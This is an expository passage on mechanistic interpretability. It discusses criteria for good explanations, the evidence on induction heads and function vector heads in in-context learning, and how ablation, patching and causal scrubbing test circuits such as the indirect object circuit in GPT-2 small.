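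Precision is the average of log P(x | E) over the data that could occur if E were true. It is high when E assigns most of the probability to a few outcomes. An explanation that gives two outcomes equal probability has a precision of −1 bit, and one that gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 has about −0.47 bits. Unification is the corresponding average of co-explanation, and it is again one bit for the common switch. A researcher can calculate both before running an experiment because they depend only on what E predicts.

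Thomas Kuhn, the historian of science, listed five virtues: accuracy, consistency, scope, simplicity and fruitfulness. Ayonrinde and Jaburi equate scope with unification. They define fruitfulness as the probability that an explanation assigns to data nobody had when it was proposed, much as machine-learning researchers test a model on examples held back from training. They also count an explanation as fruitful if it helps with a practical task, such as removing a piece of knowledge from a model.

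They give three measures of simplicity. Parsimony is the number of entities that E posits. Conciseness is the number of bits needed to write E down, given what the reader already knows. Kolmogorov complexity is the length of the shortest program that generates E.

The physicist David Deutsch added that a good explanation is hard to vary. His example is the Greek myth in which winter comes because the goddess Demeter grieves each year while her daughter is in the underworld. The myth makes a testable prediction, and a false one, since it implies that winter comes everywhere at once. But a storyteller could swap in other gods and motives without changing the predictions. In the modern explanation, by contrast, the tilt of the Earth's axis accounts for winter and also for why the two hemispheres have it at opposite times, so one can't alter the tilt without spoiling the predictions. Ayonrinde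 and Jaburi put this into a formula. An explanation is hard to vary if no small edit to it would increase

log P(x | E) − k(E)

where k is some measure of complexity. If both terms are in bits, an extra assumption that takes five bits to state must make the data more than 32 times as probable to be worth adding. The formula compares E only with its near neighbours, though. The clock and the pizza differ by much more than a small edit, so both could be hard to vary.

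The fourth tradition values explanations that appeal to general laws. Ayonrinde and Jaburi include this virtue but think simplicity, fruitfulness and being hard to vary matter most when choosing between explanations. They illustrate the need for simplicity with a complete record of a network's arithmetic on some input. The record is accurate and meets their four conditions for a valid mechanistic explanation, but it does not help the reader understand how the network works.

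### Grades for four methods

Ayonrinde and Jaburi then examined how much each virtue counts in four methods, including clustering and compact proofs. Clustering sorts inputs or activations into groups and uses a typical member of each group to predict how the model treats the rest. Compact proofs turn a proposed mechanism into a mathematical guarantee about the model's performance, so a better explanation should yield a tighter guarantee or a shorter proof.

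| Method | Gives a causal mechanism | Credited with | Faulted for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clustering | No | Testable predictions; adjustable simplicity | Low accuracy for complex models; possible trouble with outliers |
| Sparse autoencoders | In part | Accuracy; some simplicity; tests on new data | Easy to vary; dictionaries that keep growing without clear reason |
| Circuit analysis | Yes | Accuracy under interventions; testable predictions | Little connection between the circuits for different tasks |
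| Compact proofs | Yes | Precision; accuracy and simplicity measured directly | No known way to get useful guarantees for much larger models |

Explanations from sparse autoencoders are easy to vary because some of their features help reconstruct the activations but hardly affect what the model does next. A researcher could change how active such a feature is and predict the model's output just as well. Compact proofs only partly meet the criterion of general laws, and the other methods don't meet it at all.

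Compact proofs get the best grades of the four methods, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi call them a promising approach. Jaburi also co-wrote one of the leading studies that use them. The comparison is also uneven because compact proofs evaluate explanations that researchers have found by other means, while the other three methods also produce explanations. The grades come from a rubric with three levels (highly, weakly or not at all virtuous) rather than from the formulas, and other researchers could grade the methods differently.

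### Simplicity depends on the measure

A sparse autoencoder with 1,024 dictionary items might need ten of them to reconstruct a typical activation, while one with 1,048,576 items might need only eight. The larger dictionary gives the more parsimonious explanation because it uses fewer items. But identifying each active item takes 10 bits with the small dictionary and 20 with the large one, for a total of 100 bits and 160 bits respectively. The small dictionary therefore gives the more concise explanation, even without counting the bits needed to describe the dictionaries themselves.

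How parsimony is measured affects which features a sparse autoencoder learns. Standard sparse autoencoders are trained to favor sparsity, a form of parsimony, and larger dictionaries tend to split one feature into several narrower ones. Earlier work by Ayonrinde and others replaced sparsity with description length. According to *Evaluating Explanations*, this change prevented unwanted splitting, gave a principled way to choose the dictionary size, and made the explanation unique.

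All three measures can give conflicting results for a single explanation. For example, one hypothesis is that a network adds modulo 113 by storing a table of answers. The table is one entity, but it has 12,769 entries when written out. A one-line program can generate it, so its Kolmogorov complexity is tiny. The clock explanation, which uses five frequencies and trigonometry, is more concise than the written-out table, but it has more parts and probably needs a longer program.

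*From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (2026) attributes such disagreements to the fact that complexity depends on the interpreter's frame of reference. It reports that the lack of a universal measure has held back automated evaluation, and proposes a description length with two parts, one for how the explanation divides up the network and one for how simple each piece is to the interpreter. This makes the trade-off explicit, but the result still depends on the interpreter's frame of reference. The measure of how hard an explanation is to vary has the same problem, because its formula includes a complexity term.

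### Whether the virtues indicate truth

If a virtue is by definition a sign of truth, calling simplicity a virtue requires showing that simpler explanations are more likely to be true. Ayonrinde and Jaburi cite philosophers who defend this claim, including Richard Swinburne and Samuel Schindler, but do not test it on neural networks.

A simple or satisfying explanation need not be true. "Output the name that is not the subject of the last clause" is a much simpler account of GPT-2 small than 26 heads in seven classes, but Wang and colleagues' results on modified sentences count heavily against it. Van Fraassen held that virtues like simplicity give people reasons to use a theory, but not to believe it. People may favour simple explanations because they can follow only a handful of interacting parts at once. Training, however, rewards a network for good predictions, which it could make with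 a mechanism that takes pages to describe. The circuit in GPT-2 small, for example, includes backup name movers, which a simpler circuit would leave out.

One logical objection to preferring precise explanations is that a precise claim cannot be more probable than a vaguer claim it implies. For example, the claim that objects fall at 9.8 metres per second squared cannot be more probable than the claim that they fall.

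One reply is that the virtues are just names for parts of a Bayesian calculation. Descriptiveness and co-explanation add up to the log-likelihood, so an explanation becomes more probable when their sum is higher for it than for its rivals. Precision then helps an explanation only when its prediction succeeds. Suppose a vague hypothesis gives each of ten outcomes a probability of 0.1, and a precise one gives 0.91 to one outcome and 0.01 to each of the rest. The odds shift towards the precise hypothesis by a factor of 9.1 if the favoured outcome occurs, and against it by a factor of ten if any other outcome does.

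Simplicity enters through the prior probabilities. If an explanation E that takes k(E) bits to state has a prior probability proportional to 2⁻ᵏ⁽ᴱ⁾, then log P(x | E) − k(E) is, up to a constant, the logarithm of its probability given the evidence x. An explanation is then hard to vary if it is more probable than any explanation close to it. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) accepts a version of this reply, and treats explanatory virtues either as prior probabilities or as restrictions on which explanations to consider.

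This works well for the virtues that involve data, but it doesn't justify a preference for simplicity. Someone who starts out favouring simple explanations will go on favouring them, other things being equal. The calculation doesn't establish why anyone should start there, which measure of simplicity to use, or whether trained networks tend to have simple mechanisms. The last of these is a factual question about training, and work on compact proofs offers a little evidence on it. *Evaluating Explanations* reports that faithful explanations led to shorter proofs and tighter guarantees. But a researcher who wants to use simplicity as a guide needs to infer faithfulness from simplicity, and this result supports only the reverse inference.

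Simplicity also does not always determine which explanation is better. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes a small model with two minimal explanations that are mirror images of each other, so any preference that treats mirror images alike must rank them equally.

### Evidence of several kinds

Researchers rarely rest a large claim on simplicity alone, and prefer to show that several different kinds of evidence support it. If two results are independent under each hypothesis, their likelihood ratios multiply. Six such results that each favour a hypothesis by three to one would together favour it by 729 to one. But if all six rely on the same faulty instrument, the last five add almost nothing.

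Convergence also has to be measured against a particular rival. Co-explanation measures how an explanation compares with the assumption that the observations are unrelated. A rival that connects the same observations differently may have just as much co-explanation.

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) makes the most explicit argument of this kind in interpretability. It argues that induction heads, a type of attention head, might be responsible for most in-context learning in large language models. In-context learning is a model's ability to use earlier text to better predict later text, without any change to its weights.

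An induction head completes patterns that have already occurred. If a text contains "Dursley" and later the first part of that name, "Durs", the head makes "ley" more likely to come next. It needs help from a head in an earlier layer:

1. The earlier head, a previous token head, copies information about each token to the position after it. The position of "ley" now also records that "Durs" came before.
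2. At the second "Durs", the induction head looks for a position with a record of "Durs" and attends to "ley".
3. It copies that token by raising its logit.

An induction head works on any tokens, so it can continue a random sequence that appeared once earlier in the context. Olsson and colleagues define induction heads by their behavior on repeated random tokens. The head must attend to the token that followed the current token's previous occurrence, and it must raise the attended token's logit.

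They measured in-context learning by the loss, a penalty that is large when a model gives the actual next token a low probability. Their score was the difference between the average loss at the 500th token of a text and at the 50th. They examined 34 models over the course of training and ablated individual heads more than 50,000 times. They gave six arguments:

- **Co-occurrence.** Early in training, between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens, the score rises abruptly from under 0.15 to about 0.4 nats, a unit of loss. Induction heads appear in the same window. Neither change happens in models with one layer, which cannot combine two heads in sequence.
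- **Changed architecture.** The researchers altered some models so that a head could look up a mixture of each token and the one before it. An induction head then needs only one layer. One-layer models now showed the jump, and two-layer models showed it earlier.
- **Ablation.** Removing the induction heads from small models without MLPs eliminated almost all in-context learning.
- **Examples.** In a model with 13 billion parameters, some heads that met the definition also did more abstract things. One followed a sentence through its English, French and German versions. Another learned arbitrary number labels for pairs such as a colour and an animal, and put about 65% of its attention on earlier examples of the right category.
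- **Mechanism.** In a two-layer model without MLPs, the researchers could read the algorithm from the weights and could see no other mechanism that would produce in-context learning. They suggested that the same matching process would handle more abstract patterns if it worked on more abstract features.
- **Continuity.** Small and large models look alike on every measurement, so the simplest assumption is that they use the same mechanism.

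Olsson and colleagues also rated how well each argument supports the claim that induction heads account for *most* in-context learning:

| Argument | Small, without MLPs | Small, with MLPs | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Co-occurrence | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Changed architecture | Medium | Medium | Weak |
| Ablation | Strong | Medium | None |
| Examples | None | None | Plausibility only |
| Mechanism | Weak | None | None |
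| Continuity | None | None | Analogy only |
| Overall | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" rates the overall evidence for the more modest claim that induction heads contribute something to in-context learning as strong for small attention-only models and small models with MLPs, and medium for large models.

The overall row shows only the rating of the best argument in each column, so agreement between arguments doesn't raise the rating. For large models, the best argument is co-occurrence, which is only a correlation, and Olsson and colleagues ran no ablations on these models. In the text, though, they say the arguments together make "a relatively strong, though not conclusive, case".

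How much the arguments add to one another depends on the rival explanation. Olsson and colleagues suggested a good rival themselves, which is that the sudden change may be the point at which a model first learns to combine heads from different layers. Induction heads would then appear together with many other useful combinations, and in large models those others could produce most of the in-context learning. This rival predicts the co-occurrence just as well, so that evidence has a likelihood ratio near one. It does poorly on the ablations in small models and on the altered one-layer models, which show the jump even though they have no earlier layer of heads to combine with. Neither result is strong evidence about large models, which have many more heads and therefore more room for other combinations. The argument from continuity between small and large models cannot supply that evidence,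 because it assumes that the simplest extrapolation is correct.

### Two meanings of in-context learning

The arguments from co-occurrence, changed architecture and ablation also use the same loss-based score for in-context learning. Olsson and colleagues noted that many researchers use "in-context learning" to mean few-shot learning, in which a prompt gives several examples of a task and the model has to continue. They preferred the loss-based score because it did not depend on a choice of tasks, and they expected it to correlate with few-shot performance on average.

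*Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023) proposes an alternative explanation of few-shot learning. Suppose a prompt pairs Greece with Athens and China with Beijing, then gives Egypt. Certain attention heads produce a signal that represents the task, "give the capital". Researchers can average this signal over many such prompts to get a function vector. When they add it to the model's activations on a prompt without useful examples, the model often does the task. In the language model GPT-J, some of the heads with the largest effect were induction heads, but others did not behave like induction heads on repeated random tokens.

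Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared two explanations of in-context learning, induction heads and function vector heads, in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They scored every head on both functions and took the top 2% for each. The two groups shared no heads in seven models and 5% to 15% of their heads in the other five. But the scores were correlated, and in most models a typical function vector head had a higher induction score than about 90% to 95% of all heads.

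This correlation made the first ablation results misleading. When Yin and Steinhardt removed the heads with the highest induction scores, few-shot accuracy fell by more than when they removed random heads. But when they repeated the test and kept the top function vector heads, removing induction heads from models with more than a billion parameters reduced accuracy about as little as removing random heads. Removing function vector heads while keeping the top induction heads still reduced accuracy a great deal. Much of the apparent effect of induction heads had come from heads that also act as function vector heads.

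The loss-based score gave the opposite ranking. In models with more than 345 million parameters, removing induction heads changed the score more than removing function vector heads, though the difference shrank as models grew. Yin and Steinhardt think their conclusion differs from earlier ones mainly because of the choice of measure. Scale also matters, since removing either kind of head had a similar effect on few-shot accuracy in the smallest model.

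A sceptic could object that ablation understates the role of induction heads, because other heads may take over. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) provides good evidence that they do. Removing the five strongest induction heads from various models never eliminated the ability to use repetition in random text, the task that defines these heads. The loss of this ability ranged from 3.6% in GPT-2 large to 63.7%. It would be implausible to conclude from the GPT-2 large result that induction heads contribute almost nothing to induction. The objection is weaker against Yin and Steinhardt, who removed up to 20% of all heads, but their result does not entirely rule out compensation.

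MLPs make copying harder to explain in small models too. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) removed the top induction head from several small models and compared the damage with that from removing 24 random heads. The effect on copying was weak or not significant in GPT-2 models but clear in three models from other families. Removing the MLP in the same layer did comparable or greater damage. This fits the lower rating Olsson and colleagues gave their ablation evidence for small models with MLPs.

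### Changing what the model learns

Induction heads could still be necessary for few-shot learning earlier in training. Yin and Steinhardt found that induction heads appear at around step 1,000 of 143,000, and function vector heads at around step 16,000. Many function vector heads had high induction scores early on and lost them later, while no induction head became a strong function vector head. Few-shot accuracy also began to improve at about the time induction heads appeared. Yin and Steinhardt conjectured that induction is a stepping stone to the more complex mechanism. They also considered that function vector heads might combine induction with something else, but this fits badly with the damage from removing function vector heads that have low induction scores.

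Watching heads change during ordinary training can't show whether one change helps cause a later one or the timing is a coincidence. In *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025) therefore trained two one-billion-parameter models on the same text, but for one model they ignored the loss on every token that an induction head could have predicted by copying, which was 31.7% of all tokens. This removed most of the reward for learning induction, and the model developed fewer and weaker induction heads. Its final accuracy on repeated random tokens was 66% below that of the normal model. Ignoring the same number of tokens at random had almost no such effect in a shorter run, so the effect came from which tokens were ignored.

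The altered model still learned few-shot tasks whose answers do not appear in the prompt. Its average accuracy over 34 such tasks was 19.5%, against 20.6% for the normal model. Some tasks have only a few possible answers, so the right one often appears among the examples by chance and a model can score by copying it. When Şahin and colleagues excluded those cases, the altered model scored higher than the normal one, 22.1% against 15.1%. It learned the tasks at about the same point in training, without the sudden change that Olsson and colleagues had observed. It also developed function vector heads.

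This is strong evidence against the view that few-shot learning of this kind requires the sudden formation of induction heads. It is weaker evidence against the stepping-stone conjecture, because the altered model still had some induction heads and the main comparison used only one training run per condition. The altered model also did worse on most few-shot tasks that do require copying from the prompt, as we would expect if induction heads matter for those tasks.

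Şahin and colleagues then re-examined the loss-based score. The normal model showed the familiar jump and the altered model showed none, even though both learned the few-shot tasks. When they calculated the score only for tokens that copying could not predict, the jump disappeared from the normal model too. The jump that Olsson and colleagues had measured consistently across many models was mostly due to the models learning to copy.

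*Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) provides newer evidence for the original claim. It reports that suppressing the formation of induction heads during training worsens in-context learning, and that encouraging their formation improves it. This intervention is more direct than any that Olsson and colleagues made on large models. But it measures in-context learning with a version of their score, so it supports the claim about loss and neither strengthens nor weakens the claim about few-shot tasks.

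### Rivals or partners

Ayonrinde and Jaburi cite induction heads as an example of unification, since models appear to reuse them for many tasks. Whether the example holds up depends partly on how broadly one defines induction. Olsson and colleagues included "fuzzy" matching from the start, in which the earlier pattern only resembles the current one. *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* (2026) proves that a two-layer induction circuit can do a form of this by spreading its attention over contexts that match to different degrees. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (2025) found heads that copy whole concepts made up of several tokens. Using "induction" to cover more kinds of head unifies more behaviour but makes the explanation less precise.

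The two explanations may overlap. *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) describes "symbolic induction heads", which continue patterns of abstract variables where ordinary induction heads continue patterns of tokens. It suggests that these heads produce function vectors. If so, function vectors would be the output of a more abstract kind of induction, and the two explanations would no longer be true rivals.

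*In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) tested this idea on Gemma 2-2B with two rules. In one, the third item of a sequence repeats the first (ABA), and in the other it repeats the second (ABB). Adding the right function vector to prompts without examples raised accuracy from 1% to 86% for ABA and from 11% to 89% for ABB. If the vector simply replaces the output of the symbolic induction heads, removing those heads should make no difference once the vector is added. Removing them made no difference for ABB but lowered accuracy for ABA to 65%, so the heads must contribute something to ABA that the vector does not supply.

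The relative importance of the two kinds of head also depends on how a model is built. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) compared a standard model with models that gained layers during training or ran the same layers repeatedly. Like Yin and Steinhardt, it spared the top heads of one kind while removing the other. Function vector heads remained important in all the models, but removing many induction heads reduced few-shot performance more in the grown and looped models than in the standard one. Yin and Steinhardt's conclusion may therefore be specific to one family of models, just as the original claim was specific to one measure. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) states that induction heads causally support in-context learning in a small model without MLPs, but for larger models it claims only that a more complex mechanism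 retains the same core principle of matching and retrieval.

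## What interventions on a network can rule out

A test supports a hypothesis only if some rival hypothesis predicts a different result. "Strong Inference", a 1964 paper by the biophysicist John Platt, proposes a method based on this principle. Scientists write down several hypotheses, devise an experiment whose possible outcomes would each exclude at least one of them, run it, and repeat the process with the hypotheses that remain. Platt believed that molecular biology and high-energy physics had advanced unusually fast because their researchers routinely worked this way.

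Deborah Mayo, a philosopher of statistics, states the requirement without a list of rivals. A hypothesis passes a severe test, in her sense, if the data agree with it and the test would very probably have produced worse agreement if the hypothesis were false. This is more demanding than Platt's method, which excludes only listed rivals, because a hypothesis can be false in ways that nobody has listed. Van Fraassen's worry about a bad lot therefore applies in full to Platt's method.

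Even a precise, repeated intervention on a network isn't a severe test of a hypothesis if a rival predicts the same result. Suppose one hypothesis is that an attention head copies names, and a rival is that it only signals that some name should come next. Both predict that removing the head will lower the right name's score. Measuring how the removal changes the gap between the right name's score and the wrong one's would separate them, because a general signal would raise both scores.

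### Three interventions and the rivals they leave

Replacing an activation with zeros or random noise may do damage merely because such values never occur when the model processes real text. Using an average activation, or the activation from a single other sentence (resample ablation), avoids much of this problem. But Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) point out in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* that these replacements delete only the information that varies between the sentences used. If every test sentence calls for a name, a head's average output still contains the information that a name comes next.

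When ablating a component damages a behaviour, we can rule out the hypothesis that the component plays no part in it, but the result doesn't tell us what the component does. A null result is also weak evidence that the component is uninvolved, because other components may compensate, as the backup name mover heads in GPT-2 small did when the name mover heads were ablated.

Activation patching can test whether a particular component carries information that affects a model's answer. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) gives the example of a model that completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris". If patching one component's activation from this prompt into "The Colosseum is in" makes the model answer "Paris" instead of "Rome", the component carries something that differs between the prompts and affects the answer. That could be the city, the country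 or the landmark itself, and telling them apart requires further prompts that vary them separately.

Causal scrubbing, which researchers at Redwood Research introduced in 2022, tests a whole hypothesis at once:

1. For each component, the researcher states which facts about the input matter to its role.
2. The researcher replaces its activation with one from a random input that agrees on those facts and may differ in everything else. Each path through the network gets its own replacements.
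3. If the hypothesis is right, the model should perform about as well as before.

For example, one might claim that a head's output encodes only whether the repeated name came first or second. Replacing that output with the head's output on a sentence with different names in the same order should then leave performance unchanged. If performance falls, something the hypothesis treats as irrelevant matters. But a good score is weak evidence for a vague hypothesis. The claim that every detail of the input matters to every component permits no replacements, so it gets a perfect score. The full procedure also requires a lot of computation, because the number of paths grows exponentially with the number of layers.

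| Intervention | What a positive result shows | Rivals that survive |
|---|---|---|
| Ablation | The component's usual output matters for this behaviour | The component does a different job; the replacement values caused general damage |
| Activation patching | The activation can carry a difference between two inputs through to the output | It carries several differences at once; the patch works by a route the model normally leaves inactive |
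| Causal scrubbing | On average, performance does not depend on what the hypothesis leaves out | A different algorithm uses the same information in the same places; errors cancel in the average |

### Harder tests of the indirect object circuit

One of the researchers who found the indirect object circuit in GPT-2 small later tested it with causal scrubbing on 100 sentences. The first experiment left the MLPs unrestricted and required only the paths through attention heads to match the published diagram. The model kept 50% of its usual logit difference, compared with the 87% faithfulness Wang and colleagues had reported. In a stricter version, which preserved only the direct interactions between the circuit's heads, the model kept 22%. The results varied widely between sentences.

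The researcher thought the gap arose because resampling removes more than averaging does, and because causal scrubbing tests paths, whereas the original test tested heads. In the original test, a name mover still benefited from an induction head's normal output, whichever route that output took. The researcher concluded that the circuit was probably one of the best small sets of paths, but that many other paths matter and have no short description. This is evidence against the diagram being a nearly complete account of the behaviour, but much weaker evidence against the functions that Wang and colleagues assigned to particular heads.

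Miller and colleagues varied the original faithfulness test one detail at a time. Wang and colleagues had described the circuit as a set of connections but tested it by ablating whole heads. When Miller and colleagues ablated connections instead, the scores rose substantially. The version that most closely matched the original hypothesis also took into account the token positions that the circuit specifies, and its median score was well over 100%. Scores were lower when they ignored token positions or used resample ablation instead of mean ablation.

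A score above 100% means that the circuit favours the right name more strongly than the full model does, so the ablated parts must normally weaken that preference. Other circuits have differed from the full model by much more. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) reports scores of 3.48 and 0.07, where 1 would match the full model, for circuits that handle temporarily ambiguous sentences. Adding more features to the circuits moved the scores towards 1, though not steadily.

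The percentage of the full model's performance that a circuit recovers depends on whether the logit differences are averaged over sentences before or after dividing. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two sentences are 4 and 0.5, and the circuit's are 3 and 1. Averaging first gives 2 / 2.25, or 89%. Calculating a percentage for each sentence first gives 75% and 200%, which average to 137.5%. Wang and colleagues averaged first. Miller and colleagues got much higher scores by calculating the percentages first, with a few sentences scoring in the tens of thousands of percent. An average near 100% can therefore combine sentences on which the circuit's logit difference is far below the full model's with others on which it is far above.

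Trying each ablation on a network whose mechanism is known doesn't settle which one is correct. Miller and colleagues ran such a test on tiny transformers that a compiler had built from written programs. One program computes what share of the characters so far are the letter x. In the compiled network, one connection carries only the position of each token, which is the same for every input. The connection belongs to the circuit under zero ablation, which destroys that information, but not under resample ablation, which leaves it intact. Earlier researchers had found that three automatic search methods failed to recover the true circuit fully, but they had defined the true circuit by zero ablation and searched with resampling. When Miller and colleagues used resampling for both, all three methods recovered it perfectly. The choice of ablation therefore partly defines what a circuit has to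 explain, such as whether the task includes choosing to output a name at all.

Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, scored the same 26 heads again. They measured from a baseline with the whole circuit ablated, so their percentages are not exactly comparable with the others, but the spread is clear:

| Test of the 26-head circuit | Score |
|---|---|
| Mean ablation, original test | 87% |
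| Mean ablation, Zhang and colleagues | 96% |
| Replacement values learned to match the model's output, Zhang and colleagues | 91% |
| Resample ablation, Zhang and colleagues | 64% |
| Causal scrubbing, MLPs unrestricted | 50% |
| Causal scrubbing, direct interactions only | 22% |

### The model's mistakes

A circuit that explains how a model chooses names should also choose the wrong name when the model does. GPT-2 small chose the wrong name in 884 of 100,000 new sentences. Under mean ablation, the original circuit and three kinds of circuit found by automatic methods chose the same name as the model on 97.3% to 99.5% of the sentences the model got right, but on only 11.4% to 41.7% of those it got wrong. The original circuit reproduced 15.2% of the errors.

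The rule "output the name that occurs once" describes no mechanism. It agrees with the model whenever the model is right and never when it is wrong, so it agrees on 99.1% of all sentences. The original circuit agrees with the model on about 98.8%. Agreement on ordinary sentences therefore can't distinguish the circuit from a bare statement of the task, but agreement on the model's errors can.

To check whether the errors were just close calls that any small disturbance would reverse, Zhang and colleagues compared them with successes on which the model had been equally undecided. On this task, the gap never shrank to zero. When they gave errors half the total weight in an automatic search for a circuit, agreement on errors rose from 9.3% to 37.0%, but agreement on successes fell from 98.7% to 91.0%.

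Restoring omitted heads worked better. Zhang and colleagues searched for additions to the original circuit and selected 63 head outputs at particular token positions. On 26,000 new sentences, adding these raised agreement on errors from 14.2% to 75.1%, while agreement on successes fell only from 99.3% to 98.9%. Random additions with the same structure raised agreement on errors to at most 41.3%, so the gain did not come merely from having more heads. Tilting the circuit's output towards the repeated name raised it to 20.4%, so the errors are not just a general bias towards that name.

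Part of the missing computation concerns the object being given. In phrases like "gave a bone to", information about the object changes what the S-inhibition heads pick up about the repeated name, and the name movers then copy the wrong name. Replacing that information with the corresponding information for "snack" restored the right name on 107 of the 137 errors that the additions had recovered. One of the circuit's discoverers had earlier suggested something similar: a bone makes "a dog" a plausible recipient, so further components probably adjust the circuit to the object's meaning.

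These findings count against the 26 heads as a complete explanation, but they support the core of the original explanation. When the researchers fed only the altered S-inhibition signal to the original circuit's name movers, the circuit made the model's mistake on 120 of the 137 sentences. The missing parts act largely through heads that Wang and colleagues already identified, and in the way they described. The gap between successes and errors does not appear in every circuit. One automatically discovered circuit for completing Python documentation reproduced 69% of its model's errors and 66% of the model's successes.

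### When the worse circuit scores higher

Researchers use faithfulness both to judge a finished circuit and to choose between circuits. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether the better of two circuits of the same size gets the higher faithfulness score. For most tasks, they counted a circuit as better if it gave the full model's answer more often on held-out prompts when they replaced all activations outside it with activations from other prompts. They computed the faithfulness score on a separate set of prompts by measuring how closely the circuit's output probabilities matched the full model's.

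Four automatic methods produced circuits for four language-model tasks, including the indirect object task. Under resample ablation, the worse circuit got the higher score in 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs, depending on the method. In those pairs, the worse circuit agreed with the model on only about one to two percentage points fewer prompts on average. Each set contained just 100 prompts, so chance could account for many of these small differences.

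The results for edited versions of the indirect object circuit are harder to dismiss. Geng and colleagues replaced some of the published circuit's connections and compared each version with the original. Under mean ablation, which Wang and colleagues had used, the worse circuit scored higher in 33.9% of comparisons and was worse by 6.6 points on average. Under resampling, it scored higher in only 4.4% of comparisons, and the average loss was 0.33 points.

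Geng and colleagues blame what they call context distortion. Ablating everything outside a circuit also changes the inputs to the parts that remain, and a circuit may score well because it tolerates those changes. To test this, they took 100 wrong rankings that appeared on both sets of prompts and restored some of the full model's normal signals outside the circuits. This reversed 96 of the rankings on both sets. In 60 cases, restoring about 5% of the available groups of connections was enough.

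The search allowed up to 50 attempts per pair, and a restored signal may give a circuit information it could not have computed. The repairs are therefore good evidence that a circuit's surroundings affect its ranking, but they do not identify the true mechanism. The measure of which circuit is better is also limited, because it relies on ablation too and a circuit can match the model's answers without working in the same way.

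### Patching a single direction

Researchers who take a feature to be a direction often patch along that direction alone and leave the rest of the activation unchanged. To patch from prompt A into prompt B along a direction v of length one, they change B's activation to

act(B) + (p(A) − p(B)) × v

where p(A) and p(B) are the positions of the two activations along v. They often find v by distributed alignment search, a method that adjusts the direction until the patch changes the output in the intended way.

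Makelov and colleagues showed that such a patch can succeed by a route the network doesn't normally use. Their smallest example is a network that copies a number x. It computes three hidden values, h₁ = x, h₂ = 0 and h₃ = x, and outputs 2h₂ + h₃. The network copies x through h₃. The value h₁ varies with the input but doesn't affect the output, and h₂ is always zero, though changing it would change the output.

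Suppose the network runs on 1, and we patch in activations from a run on 5. Patching h₃ changes the hidden values from (1, 0, 1) to (1, 0, 5), and the output becomes 5. Patching along the diagonal between h₁ and h₂ instead changes the hidden values to (3, 2, 1), and the output is again 5. This second patch uses the difference in h₁ between the two runs to change h₂. The two patches are equally good if we judge them only by the output.

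The same thing happened in GPT-2 small. Makelov and colleagues looked in two places for the signal that determines which position the name movers avoid. One was the MLP in layer 8, which lies between the S-inhibition heads and the name movers, and to which Wang and colleagues had attributed no significant role. The other was the running total that all components add to. The table shows how much of the logit difference each patch removed. Above 100%, the wrong name had the higher logit on average.

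| Location | One direction | That direction without its disconnected part | Whole activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP in layer 8 | 46.7% | 13.5% | −8% |
| Running total after layer 8 | 140.7% | 127.5% | 123.6% |

The disconnected part of a direction has no effect on later components. An MLP in GPT-2 small compresses 3,072 hidden values into 768, so at least three quarters of its hidden dimensions are disconnected. For the running total, Makelov and colleagues counted as disconnected the part that does not affect the three name movers. The direction in the MLP depends heavily on its disconnected part, as the diagonal does in the toy network, but the direction in the running total barely does.

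The finding also bears on where models store facts. The ROME method changes a fact, such as the city where the Eiffel Tower stands, with a small edit to one MLP's weights. Other researchers had found that it works even in layers where the fact doesn't seem to be stored. Makelov and colleagues showed that, across a range of layers in the larger GPT-2 XL, the edit closely resembles a patch along one direction and relies on the disconnected part. A successful edit is therefore poor evidence that the edited layer stores the fact.

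Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), several of whom had developed distributed alignment search, reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They argue that activations naturally vary in directions that later components ignore, so a good direction will often have a disconnected part.

They illustrate this with h₃ in the copying network. Removing the disconnected part of h₃ and patching along the rest moves the output from 1 to only 1.8, so the test for an illusion rejects h₃, the right direction. That result depends on leaving the remaining part at its reduced length. If we rescale it to length one, as the patching formula requires, the hidden values become (1, 1.6, 1.8) and the output is 5. But the misleading diagonal then passes too, because its connected part points the same way. Without rescaling, the diagonal moves the output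 to 2.6, more than h₃ does. Either way, the test fails to pick out the right direction in this network. Makelov and colleagues themselves call the distinction artificial in the toy case, since rotating the hidden values gives the diagonal the role of h₃.

Wu and colleagues also find the evidence from GPT-2 weak. The patch in the MLP made the model choose the other name only 4.2% of the time, which they regard as a failure to find anything. The logit difference can fall a lot without changing the answer. If the probability of the right name drops from 50.5% to 50.25%, the logit difference falls by about half, but the model still gives that name the higher probability. Makelov and colleagues had defended their measure by arguing that several components often share a signal, so three with an effect of this size could together reverse the answer. Wu and colleagues have a stronger objection to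 the experiments on facts. The search fitted each direction to a single pair of facts, so the direction may only insert the other answer. This objection applies less to the experiments on names, because Makelov and colleagues tested those directions on sentences with new names and templates.

The two groups mostly agree on the measurements but disagree about what a successful patch is evidence of. Wu and colleagues repeated the search and also found the position signal in the running total after layer 8, where their patches succeeded 70% of the time, and almost none of it in the MLP. They think a successful patch reveals a real fact about the network's causal structure, while Makelov and colleagues want to know which route the signal takes when nobody intervenes. Makelov and colleagues concede that the MLP could contain two directions that both carry the signal and normally cancel out, and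 that patching one would reveal it, but they think such exact cancellation is unlikely to be common. They also expect a misleading direction in nearly every MLP that lies between two communicating components, and they found one even after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers.

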